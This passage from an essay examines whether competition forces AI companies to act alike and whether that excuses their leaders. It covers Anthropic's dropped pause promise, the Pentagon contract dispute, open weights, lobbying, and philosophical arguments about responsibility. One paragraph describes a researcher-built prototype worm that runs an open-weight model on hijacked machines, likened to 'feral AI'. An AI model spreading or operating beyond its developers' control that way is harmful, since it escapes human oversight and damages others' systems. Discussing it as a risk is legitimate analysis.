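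Drago's main example of steering is renewable energy. Governments and investors funded solar and wind power when it was still too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. Production grew, costs fell, and now it can compete. He wants investors and engineers to do the same for AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. This would be a case of differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

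The analogy with solar power is weakest on the most important point, the buyer's incentive to switch. Electricity from a solar panel does the same job as electricity from coal, so a buyer gives up little by switching. But an employer who wants to stop paying wages cannot do so by buying a tool that helps employees. Drago partly answers this by arguing that far more people would buy tools that keep them in work than there are firms seeking to automate, so the makers of those tools could learn and improve faster. But he accepts that this market would shrink if many of its customers lost their incomes first, and he calls both visions speculative.

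His stronger objection is that Mechanize's position is hard to falsify. Mechanize can explain any adoption of a technology by saying that its advantage was overwhelming, and any refusal by saying that the advantage was too small or too slow to arrive. To make the claim testable, Mechanize would have to say in advance how large an advantage must be, and how soon it must come, to be irresistible.

Drago also argues that people who really thought their cause was inevitable would not need to recruit anyone. This goes too far, because someone can be sure that a bridge will be built and still want it built sooner, or want the contract to build it. The job advertisement shows only that Mechanize thinks the date depends on what people do.

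### What a fixed destination leaves open

The date may matter a great deal. Online critics of the essay made this point by arguing that even if a car is certain to stop, its passengers care whether the driver brakes or hits a wall.

Suppose that full automation is certain, and that the necessary safeguards, such as reliable safety tests and a way to share the income, take ten years on average to develop. If they are equally likely to be completed at any moment, the probability that they are ready when automation arrives after $T$ years is

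$$1-e^{-T/10}.$$

If automation arrives in 5 years, the probability that the safeguards are ready is about 39 per cent. If it arrives in 15, the probability is about 78 per cent. The extra decade would double the chance, provided that people keep working on the safeguards, but it would also delay any cures by ten years. Somebody has to weigh the safer outcome against the later cures. Even if automation is certain to come, that doesn't help them decide, and it isn't a reason to hurry.

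The order of inventions may also be open. Drago sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computer networks must come before tools for defending them. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, reaches a similar middle position after asking how technology would turn out if history ran again. He thinks early accidents have lasting effects, because a technology that gets ahead attracts more research and users. Major technologies would probably still appear eventually in some form, but policy can greatly affect their timing, order and details.

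Barnett and colleagues concede part of this. They write that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" even for a technology that nobody can forgo entirely, and delay and regulation are most of what many of their critics want. So their claim that the only choice is whether to hasten automation is too strong by their own account.

### Technologies that people refused or abandoned

Past cases of restraint differ in how much people gave up, and this limits what they can show about AI.

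Germline editing changes the genes of a human embryo in a way that its descendants will inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Dozens of countries prohibit the practice, which shows that even rival governments can forbid something technically feasible, although a determined researcher can still break the rule. But these governments have given up little so far, because parents at risk of passing on a disease can often have embryos screened instead, and any advantage to a country would take a generation to appear. Mechanize makes the same point about human cloning. AI, by contrast, can earn money within months of its release.

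Airlines gave up supersonic airliners, even though these were a commercial product. The US Congress stopped funding an American model in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and no airliner has flown as fast since. Concorde burned a great deal of fuel to carry about a hundred people, so airlines didn't give up large profits when they retired it. But the ban had closed many of the routes on which a supersonic airliner might have made money. The law partly determines how profitable a technology is, and AI companies' profits will depend partly on their liability for the harm their products do. Bans can also be reversed, and Donald Trump ordered the reversal of this one in 2025.

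Neighbouring countries with the same scientific knowledge have made opposite choices about nuclear power. France gets roughly two-thirds of its electricity from it, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Austria finished building a nuclear plant, but in 1978 its voters narrowly refused to let it open. So a country can choose to reject a technology even after paying for it. Barnett and colleagues reply that a country without reactors can burn coal or gas, which did make refusal easier. Austria could also buy electricity from its neighbours without falling far behind them, whereas a country that refused advanced AI might fall behind faster.

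Barnett and colleagues propose nuclear weapons as the fairer test, because nothing else can do what they do. They argue that the weapons' power helps explain why many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Yet by Maas's count, governments have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Most of the governments that considered this overwhelming military advantage were evidently able to resist it. Some had an ally's protection or faced an ally's threats, and AI developers have no close equivalent to either.

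Nine countries have nuclear weapons, though, and some technologies are dangerous even if only one party builds them. If 30 governments each have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 per cent. With five developers it is $0.9^{5}$, or about 59 per cent. Few companies can afford to build the most advanced AI, so universal restraint is more plausible than it would be in a crowded industry. A treaty or a shared law would improve the odds further, because the decisions would no longer be independent.

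Maas assembled dozens of cases of delay and restraint but is cautious about applying them to AI. In several cases, the technology needed years of work before it could make money, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. He thinks these features are weaker or absent in AI. It can also be hard to tell restraint from failure. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to a taste for touring and the masculine image of petrol engines, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

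The closest commercial parallel may be the smartphone. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits, in ThePrint's *AI dominance is not inevitable. The argument is both misleading and exaggerated* (2026), recalls that Americans came to regard phones and social media as a fact of life, until evidence of harm to teenagers led school districts to ban phones. Companies kept selling phones and adults kept using them, but the bans restricted where children could use them. For technologies this profitable, history is better evidence that societies can impose limits of this kind, or delay adoption, than that they can refuse the technology permanently.

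### "Survival of the fittest" in the Gilded Age

Before AI, some Americans used the language of natural selection to defend large fortunes. Herbert Spencer, an English philosopher, coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie used the phrase in his essay *Wealth* (1889), where he wrote of the law of competition: "It is here; we cannot evade it". He thought the law might be hard on individuals but was "best for the race".

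Carnegie claimed that competition was both inevitable and good, as Mechanize now claims of automation. But in the same essay he argued that the rich should give away their fortunes for the public benefit during their lifetimes. The sociologist William Graham Sumner reached a conclusion more favorable to the rich, calling millionaires a product of natural selection.

Historians disagree about how common such arguments were. Richard Hofstadter's *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944) made the standard case that Darwinian ideas gave conservatives a powerful defence of unrestrained competition. Irvin Wyllie replied in 1959 that few businessmen had used them, and that most justified their wealth by Christianity, hard work and good character. Robert Bannister went further in *Social Darwinism: Science and Myth* (1979), arguing that "social Darwinist" was largely a label that reformers attached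 to their opponents. Many who did appeal to Darwin, including supporters of eugenics, wanted more government. Mike Hawkins later argued that Darwinian social thought was widespread but served many political causes.

On either side's account, the language of selection did not lead to any one political conclusion. Carnegie used it to justify the system that made him rich, which is the kind of use that critics of the AI industry fear. Bannister's objection applies to those critics as well. "Technocalvinism" is also a name chosen by an opponent. Its central charge is that Barnett and his colleagues hold nobody to blame, a claim they never put in writing.

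## What AI companies and governments did under competitive pressure

Mechanize's founders and the defenders of the Darwinian framing both assume that competition leaves the people who run AI companies little room to act differently from one another. This assumption can be tested against the industry's recent decisions. If the same-position claim is right, rivals should come to behave alike, and when one company refuses to do something, another should do it on a similar scale. If companies in similar positions behave differently for years and lose little by it, the claim is wrong or at least too strong.

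Convergence alone doesn't prove much, because rivals can also become alike by copying each other's good ideas, or because a large customer imposes the same terms on all of them. What they converged on and who set the terms also matter.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development and release of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense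 "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic had built its reputation on safety, so it had more reason than most companies to keep the promise. Its leaders gave it up anyway, which is fair evidence that competition puts pressure on whoever runs an AI company. But they gave it up before any rival had overtaken Anthropic during a pause. The company writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

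In a blog post about the change, Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons other than rivalry. It says that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It quotes the research institute RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would have the same trouble with tests and security, though it could wait. Anthropic also says that it met its existing standard alone and "at reasonable costs". That standard includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

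Anthropic's promise had been weakening for some time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, trace an exception that was in the policy from the start. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024 it could do so if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also point out that it lowered none of its existing protections.

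OpenAI adopted a similar exception six months after Anthropic widened its own. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It sets itself four conditions:

- It must confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must announce the adjustment publicly.
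- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when it appeared. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because a company adds less to a danger that somebody else has already created. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the condition is met. In 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

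By the spring of 2025, two leading rivals had each written that they could set aside some of their own rules if a competitor was careless. One reckless company could therefore give both an excuse at once, though the leaders of each would still have to decide to use it.

Companies have also converged on stricter practices. Within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so. Williams and Freund worry that companies will now follow Anthropic in the other direction, citing its decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

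Anthropic replaced the promise with conditional ones. It says it will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It says it will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can show its own models are safe, but Anthropic cannot yet do the same. It thus claims to prefer shared restraint to racing alone. If so, it is in the kind of race that changed expectations could prevent. But the standard of proof is demanding, and a single secretive rival could keep the second commitment from ever taking effect. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

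Clark's *Import AI 467* reproduces a 2026 statement signed by roughly 1,300 employees across the AI industry, including the chief executive of Anthropic and senior scientists at OpenAI and Google. The signatories write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing this automation deliberately.

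The signatories have first-hand experience of these pressures, but the statement also serves their interests because it explains why they carry on. Jack Clark, who publicised it, is a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories' request for a brake on their own companies makes the statement more credible, because people who only wanted an excuse would have little reason to ask for one. However, asking a government to develop a brake requires much less sacrifice than using it.

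### Where companies have differed

In April 2026, two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed the general release of a model, Mythos, because its leaders feared it was too good at breaking into computer systems. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which were to develop defences and share them. No law required the delay, and Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else in the meantime.

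It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up by not putting Mythos on general sale. The selected companies are among the richest customers in the world, and news that a model is too dangerous for general sale is also good advertising. If Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, it also had less to lose from a delay than a company trying to catch up. But it could instead have used that lead to sell Mythos to as many customers as possible before anyone else had a comparable model.

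Companies disagree about whether to publish their models' weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer's permission. Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, while Anthropic has kept Claude's private. Google publishes the weights of smaller models but not those of its main Gemini models. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models.

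Once an AI company releases a model's weights, it can't cut off access to the copies people run on their own machines. Clark describes a prototype computer worm that takes advantage of this by running an open-weight model on the machines it hijacks. Researchers built the worm, but a version loose on the internet would come close to what Boudry and Friederich call feral AI.

These differences are good evidence against the claim that all AI companies behave alike, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that companies in the same position do. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta, unlike developers of closed models, was not in the business of selling access to AI. Anthropic does sell access, so it would lose far more by giving its best model away. A company that is behind may also gain users by publishing its weights. Companies have also converged somewhat. In August 2025, months after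 DeepSeek's free model drew worldwide attention, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019, though it kept its best models closed.

Leaders also have more freedom when investors can't dismiss them. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes Anthropic's arrangements for going public. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. The seven co-founders own a holding company whose single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. They keep that vote even if they give away 80 per cent of their equity, as each has pledged to do. They lose it if the holding company has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

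Public shareholders who wanted faster growth could therefore complain or sell their shares, but they could not vote the founders out. The founders of Meta and Google have comparable voting power. Leaders of several AI companies can thus act against shareholders' wishes, though this does not show how they will use that freedom. Voting control also does not protect them from pressure from rivals, whom Kaplan blamed for the decision to drop the promise to pause. But if Anthropic's founders weaken a safeguard in future, they will find it hard to blame impatient shareholders.

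### The military replaces a supplier

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best test of replacement. In February 2026, Claude was the only model of its kind on the military's classified systems, through a partnership with the contractor Palantir. A senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic therefore had an unusually strong bargaining position for a supplier.

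Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute from a court opinion. With the other companies' decisions added, the sequence was:

- **January 2026.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts.
- **23 February.** Elon Musk's company xAI reached a deal for classified work.
- **26 February.** Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.
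- **27 February.** The government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own deal hours later, as Kahn (2026) reported.
- **6 March.** The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.
- **28 April.** Google confirmed that it had signed too, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies.

The original deadline would have fallen on 2 September. Nine days later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the work was nearly done. The *Dispatches* essay had predicted that the administration would have to accept defeat because Claude was so deeply embedded. That prediction was wrong at least for the classified networks, where the military took about seven months to replace a supplier it had depended on.

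The replacements differed from Anthropic and from each other. Anthropic's bans applied even to uses the law allowed. The contract quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently controlling weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI says that running the model only in the cloud, keeping its own filters and involving its staff provide further protection. The Intercept (2026) replied that the public had to take this on trust, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

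OpenAI soon tightened the contract. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording against domestic surveillance, which covers personal data that officials buy from brokers. Legal experts told Nolan that officials may lawfully buy such data, so this part of the contract is stricter than the law. OpenAI had faced pressure from customers and employees to add restrictions, and from the Pentagon to have fewer.

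Google drew less public anger than OpenAI, although its terms appear looser. The lawyer Charlie Bullock told Nolan that Google must remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use. He did not find this obligation in the part of the contract that OpenAI has published. The suppliers all accepted the one condition that the Pentagon insisted on, but many of their other terms differed.

Four leading developers were negotiating over classified work in February, and one of them refused. That is a small sample. Suppose that each had a 95 per cent chance of accepting, as a strong version of the same-position claim would imply. The probability that exactly one refuses is

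$$4 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^3 \approx 17\%.$$

If each had only a 75 per cent chance of accepting, the probability of exactly one refusal would be $4 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^3$, or about 42 per cent. A single refusal therefore favours the weaker version by about two and a half to one, which is far from decisive.

The companies also did not choose independently or under the same conditions. xAI agreed before the government had punished anyone. Google signed after seeing what happened over two months to a company that refused. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered any of the eight companies terms that he had not offered Anthropic. If he had, comparing the companies' choices would reveal less about their leaders, because they would have been responding to different offers.

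Comparing Google's decisions in 2018 and 2026 holds more of the circumstances fixed. Sundar Pichai was chief executive both when Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 and when it went ahead with a new Pentagon deal in 2026, so a change of character at the top is unlikely to explain the difference. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. In 2026 nearly 600 signed a letter against the deal, a number that later grew to about a thousand. By then Google's rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon had punished the company that hadn't, and layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power across the industry.

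But Google's managers brought about some of this change themselves by making it harder for employees to press for restraint, which strengthened the pressure against it. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said that after the revolt the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise.

Google also turned down some military work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. xAI competed in the same contest, and OpenAI offered only to translate voice commands into digital instructions, without controlling drones or selecting targets. Google's conduct that spring therefore supports both readings, because it accepted the general terms its rivals had accepted but chose for itself which weapons work to do.

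Refusal harmed Anthropic less than many people feared. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) suggested that the dispute had endangered investors' money. Anthropic lost its classified work, and Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, describes how two courts have since disagreed over the government's right to blacklist it. Yet in October the company filed to sell shares to the public, and it remains one of the leading developers. The claim that competition removes whoever holds back has so far held for classified work but not for the AI industry as a whole.

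### Who sets the terms of competition

The pressure on these companies came from identifiable decisions. The Pentagon had previously accepted Anthropic's limits in a contract. Hegseth's January order changed what the military would buy, and the officials who carried it out used each company to press the others. One told Axios that the fight with Anthropic was useful for setting the tone of the other negotiations. Warren cites reports that officials hoped the May agreements would then make Anthropic give way. Other countries' use of AI may have given Hegseth a reason to move quickly, but it didn't require him to blacklist a domestic supplier.

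When the Pentagon announced the agreement with the eight companies, one of them, Reflection, had not yet released a model to the public. Customers had not had a chance to test it against rivals, so success in the market cannot explain why officials included it.

Governments can also press companies towards caution. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that companies and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

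If all six comply, the companies will have converged again, this time on more oversight. This fits the employees' statement, which implies that companies will accept a burden more readily if their rivals accept it too. But the burden is light, because several of the companies already employed safety teams and an audit can only be as demanding as the standards it applies. The accord is voluntary, though after what happened to Anthropic, a company might hesitate to offend the administration by ignoring it.

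Trump has set limits to this approach. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Earlier that month he had told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. He was citing the kind of pressure that Hendrycks describes, but other American politicians responded differently to the same rivalry. Congress declined to bar states from regulating AI, and Trump tried to achieve much the same result by executive order in December 2025. California and New York passed safety laws anyway. Rivalry with China evidently doesn't dictate a single American policy, although state legislators, unlike a president, don't have to defend the country.

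AI companies also influence government decisions by lobbying. This resembles what biologists call niche construction, in which organisms change the environment that selects them, as beavers do when they build dams. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models and exposed their developers to lawsuits. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

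The disagreement continued into the 2026 elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's investment firm helped fund a political group that opposes state regulation of AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The industry's campaign groups did poorly and those in favour of safety rules did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Companies that compete for the same customers and engineers were spending money to get opposite laws. Their leaders' beliefs may explain part of the difference, and their interests may explain some of it too, since a company that already meets a standard loses little if the law imposes it on everyone.

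When Anthropic dropped its promise, it cited the "anti-regulatory political climate", which other AI companies and their investors had helped to create by lobbying. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is that no company can hold back alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone. They acknowledge that it has taken some steps but think it has done less than its own argument requires.

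| Actor | Decision | Pressure cited | What rivals did | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause, 2026 | Rivals would carry on; one company could not build the strongest safeguards | Had copied its earlier policy; OpenAI already had an exception | Same position, though no rival had yet overtaken it |
| OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards, 2025 | A rival's release of a high-risk system | Anthropic had a similar exception | Same position |
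| AI company employees | Asked for tools to slow AI research, 2026 | No company or country can slow down alone | Senior staff of several rivals signed | Same position, as testimony |
| Anthropic | Restricted the release of Mythos, 2026 | None; it feared cyberattacks | Unclear | Discretion, perhaps helped by a lead |
| Meta, Google, Anthropic and others | Chose different policies on open weights | Varied with their businesses | Differed for years; OpenAI moved part of the way | Both |
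| Anthropic's founders | Kept voting control, 2026 | Investors' demands | Founders of Meta and Google have similar control | Discretion |
| Anthropic | Refused the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Threat of a blacklist | Accepted "lawful use" and took over the work | Both: the military replaced it, but it stayed in the industry |
| Google | Signed for classified work but left the drone contest, 2026 | Rivals had signed; refusal carried legal and business risks | Signed on differing terms; xAI stayed in the contest | Both |
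| Hegseth | Required "any lawful use", 2026 | Need to adopt AI faster than adversaries | Not a matter of company rivalry | Discretion |
| Trump | Signed the accord but opposed "robust regulation", 2026 | Competition with China | American states passed laws | Discretion |

Publicized cases may exaggerate how often companies give way to competitive pressure. A company that breaks a promise or signs a disputed contract will usually make the news, and its leaders have a reason to cite competitive pressure in their defense. Restraint can go unnoticed, as it did when Google left the drone contest in February. The public learned of it only when Bloomberg reported it more than two months later, on the day that news of the classified contract came out.

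## Whether competitive pressure excuses those who give in to it

Company leaders who cite competitive pressure may deserve blame even if they are telling the truth and anyone else in their position would have done the same. Some mean that refusing would have changed nothing, because a rival would have gone ahead anyway, while others mean that the pressure was too great to resist. A scientist with ten other job offers could use the first defence but not the second.

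### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers have discussed the replacement argument mostly through examples about weapons. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams (1973) describes George, who has just earned a doctorate in chemistry but is in poor health, has small children and can't find a job. An older chemist offers to get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will go on without George, and that the job would go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would work faster.

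If only results matter, George should accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams doubted that this was right, because he thought it left out the common idea that people are responsible for their own acts in a way they aren't for anyone else's.

In his other example, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams accepted that Jim might then be responsible, in some sense, for deaths he could have prevented, but Jim would not have made Pedro shoot. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", Williams wrote, he would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". AI companies say much the same about their rivals. When a rival speeds up, a company has more to lose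 by being cautious, but its leaders still decide whether to be cautious.

Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) defended the view, as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises it, that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. Glover saw how much people could excuse by arguing that someone else would do the same thing anyway. Somebody will always apply to be a hired killer or to run a gas chamber at Belsen, and hardly anyone thinks that this makes the work acceptable. He answered that people who say "it makes no difference" have often miscounted the consequences of what they do.

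For one thing, replacement is rarely certain. Suppose a weapons programme will kill 1,000 people if George joins it. If he refuses, there is a 90 per cent chance that an equally able chemist takes his place, and otherwise the programme fails. Refusing leaves 900 expected deaths, so it prevents 100 expected deaths. If finding the other chemist also takes up one of the programme's ten years, and the deaths fall in proportion, the expected number is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 810$, and refusing prevents 190.

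A keener replacement can reverse the result. Let $r$ be the probability of replacement and $k$ the harm the replacement would do as a multiple of George's. Leaving delay aside, refusing reduces expected harm only if

$$rk < 1.$$

With $r = 0.9$, refusing is the worse choice if the replacement would do more than about 11 per cent more harm. Anthropic reasoned this way when it dropped its promise to pause, arguing that the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace. The argument could be sound, but it depends on an estimate of $k$ that a company has a strong incentive to exaggerate. It also leaves out the company's effect on its rivals, who may be less careful because they face one more competitor.

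Even when an act does make a difference, the difference can be too small for anyone to notice. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. Some of them feel guilty, so next time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody notices the loss of a single bean, and each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover's solution is to count each bandit's harm as his share of the total. If ten AI developers hurry equally and the industry loses a year of safety testing as a result, each should count a tenth of that loss as its own.

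Glover also listed side effects that the replacement argument leaves out. A chemist who turns down weapons work can look for more useful work, and can campaign against the weapons without seeming a hypocrite. His refusal may also lower the standing of such research among his colleagues. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Such effects can be self-reinforcing, as when each person who sells a falling currency gives others a reason to sell.

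He admitted that side effects won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers may do no good by refusing. A leading AI company is in nearly the opposite position, because its competitors, employees and several governments watch what it does.

Glover suspected that concern for one's own integrity could become selfish. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman whose one good deed was giving a beggar an onion. An angel uses the onion to pull her out of a lake of fire, but when other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away because it is *her* onion, and it breaks. Even so, he warned against confusing judgements of acts with judgements of people. One can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot one captive to save nineteen others, and still think he should have done it. If that is right, showing that a company's decision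 had the best available results doesn't clear its leaders of all criticism, since they may have been glad of the excuse.

### Blame without an alternative

The other defence is that the person had no choice. It relies on the principle that people are to blame for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt attacked that principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and will tamper with Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones had no alternative, but since Black played no part in what happened, it's hard to see why Black's presence should excuse Jones.

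Some critics reply that Jones did have a small alternative, because he could have shown some sign of deciding differently before Black stepped in. Frankfurt's defenders think such a flicker of freedom is too slight to explain why Jones is to blame. Dennett (1984), in *I could not have Done Otherwise*, doubted that people apply the principle in practice. He challenged readers to name anyone who waits to find out whether a person could have done otherwise before judging whether that person is responsible.

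Executives have more freedom than Jones because they can refuse, even if the board then dismisses them. The same-position claim is a prediction about what they will do, and a prediction can be reliable even when no one is forced to act as predicted. For example, it is safe to predict that most parents will feed their children tonight.

Frankfurt proposed a narrower principle, that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. Whether they have an excuse therefore depends on their actual reasons. An executive who hated removing a safeguard, and did it only because the company would have collapsed otherwise, has some basis for an excuse. An executive who wanted to release the model early anyway has no such basis, even if competition would have forced the decision a month later. Mechanize's founders could hardly plead competition,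 because they want automation to come sooner. Anthropic is harder to judge because it gave several reasons for dropping its promise, and outsiders can't tell whether competition was decisive.

### When pressure amounts to duress

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways of answering an accusation. People who offer a justification accept responsibility but deny that they did anything wrong. People who offer an excuse admit that the act was wrong but deny full responsibility. Lawyers add mitigation, a plea for a lighter penalty without any reduction in blame.

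Companies under pressure tend to confuse justifications with excuses. "Less careful developers would take over" is a justification, while "our rivals left us no choice" is an excuse. A company that was justified should be willing to do the same thing again, whereas one that was only excused should want the pressure removed.

Duress is the usual excuse for giving in to threats, and criminal law defines it narrowly. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a defendant must have faced unlawful force, or a threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. English courts require a threat of death or serious injury, and they don't allow the defence for murder. Contract law recognises economic duress, which can release someone from an agreement, but the pressure has to be illegitimate, and ordinary commercial pressure doesn't qualify.

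Commercial loss can sometimes come closer to duress morally than it does legally, depending on what the person stands to lose and how much harm they would do to others to avoid losing it. George risks his family's security, and that should at least soften our judgement of him. When a technology company fails, its shareholders lose what they invested and its engineers can usually find other work. If its leaders believe that their product could kill large numbers of people, a loss of that size comes nowhere near excusing them. A state that faces invasion has a better excuse, which is why Hendrycks's imaginary commanders are more sympathetic than his imaginary chief executive.

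The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is the closest thing to duress in the AI industry so far, because the threat came from a government with the power to punish. Anthropic refused and is still a leading developer. This suggests that a company of reasonable firmness could resist, although Anthropic couldn't have known in February how well it would fare, and a smaller company might not have survived.

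The same-position claim, that everybody would have given in, doesn't settle whether a person of reasonable firmness would have, because the people who run AI companies are not a random sample. If boards replace executives who hold back, and investors won't fund cautious founders, everyone still in the job will be someone who gives in. Their unanimity would then result from selection, and wouldn't show how much pressure a reasonable person can stand.

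### Pressure of one's own making

The Model Penal Code also denies the defence of duress to defendants who recklessly put themselves in situations where duress was likely. English courts take a similar view of a man who joins a violent gang and later says its members threatened him.

Companies that lobby against stricter rules have a similar problem. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, so they can't fully excuse themselves by saying that no such law restrained their competitors. They still have a partial excuse, because it was the governor who vetoed the bill and some of their objections to it may have been sound. If their lobbying raised the chance of a veto by ten percentage points, they bear some responsibility for the lack of a law, but much less than if they had vetoed the bill themselves.

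Lobbying is also evidence about motives. A company that says it could slow down only under a common rule has a reason to want one, so its claim is hard to believe if it opposes every such rule that legislators propose. By this test, Anthropic, which gave SB 1047 qualified support, has a better excuse than the companies that opposed the bill, though its own products are part of the competition those companies complain about.

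### Marx and Young on people in a system

However, no single company created the whole competition, and it is less clear who is responsible for it. Karl Marx took up this question in the preface to the first edition of *Capital* (1867), where he explained that he treated capitalists and landlords as personifications of economic categories. He wrote that his view of economic development as "a process of natural history" could less than any other "make the individual responsible for relations whose creature he socially remains". A Darwinian could write almost the same about the heads of AI companies.

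Marx declined to hold individuals responsible for the social relations that formed them, but it doesn't follow that they are innocent of everything they do within those relations. Much of *Capital* draws on the reports of factory inspectors, who caught particular mill owners breaking the law.

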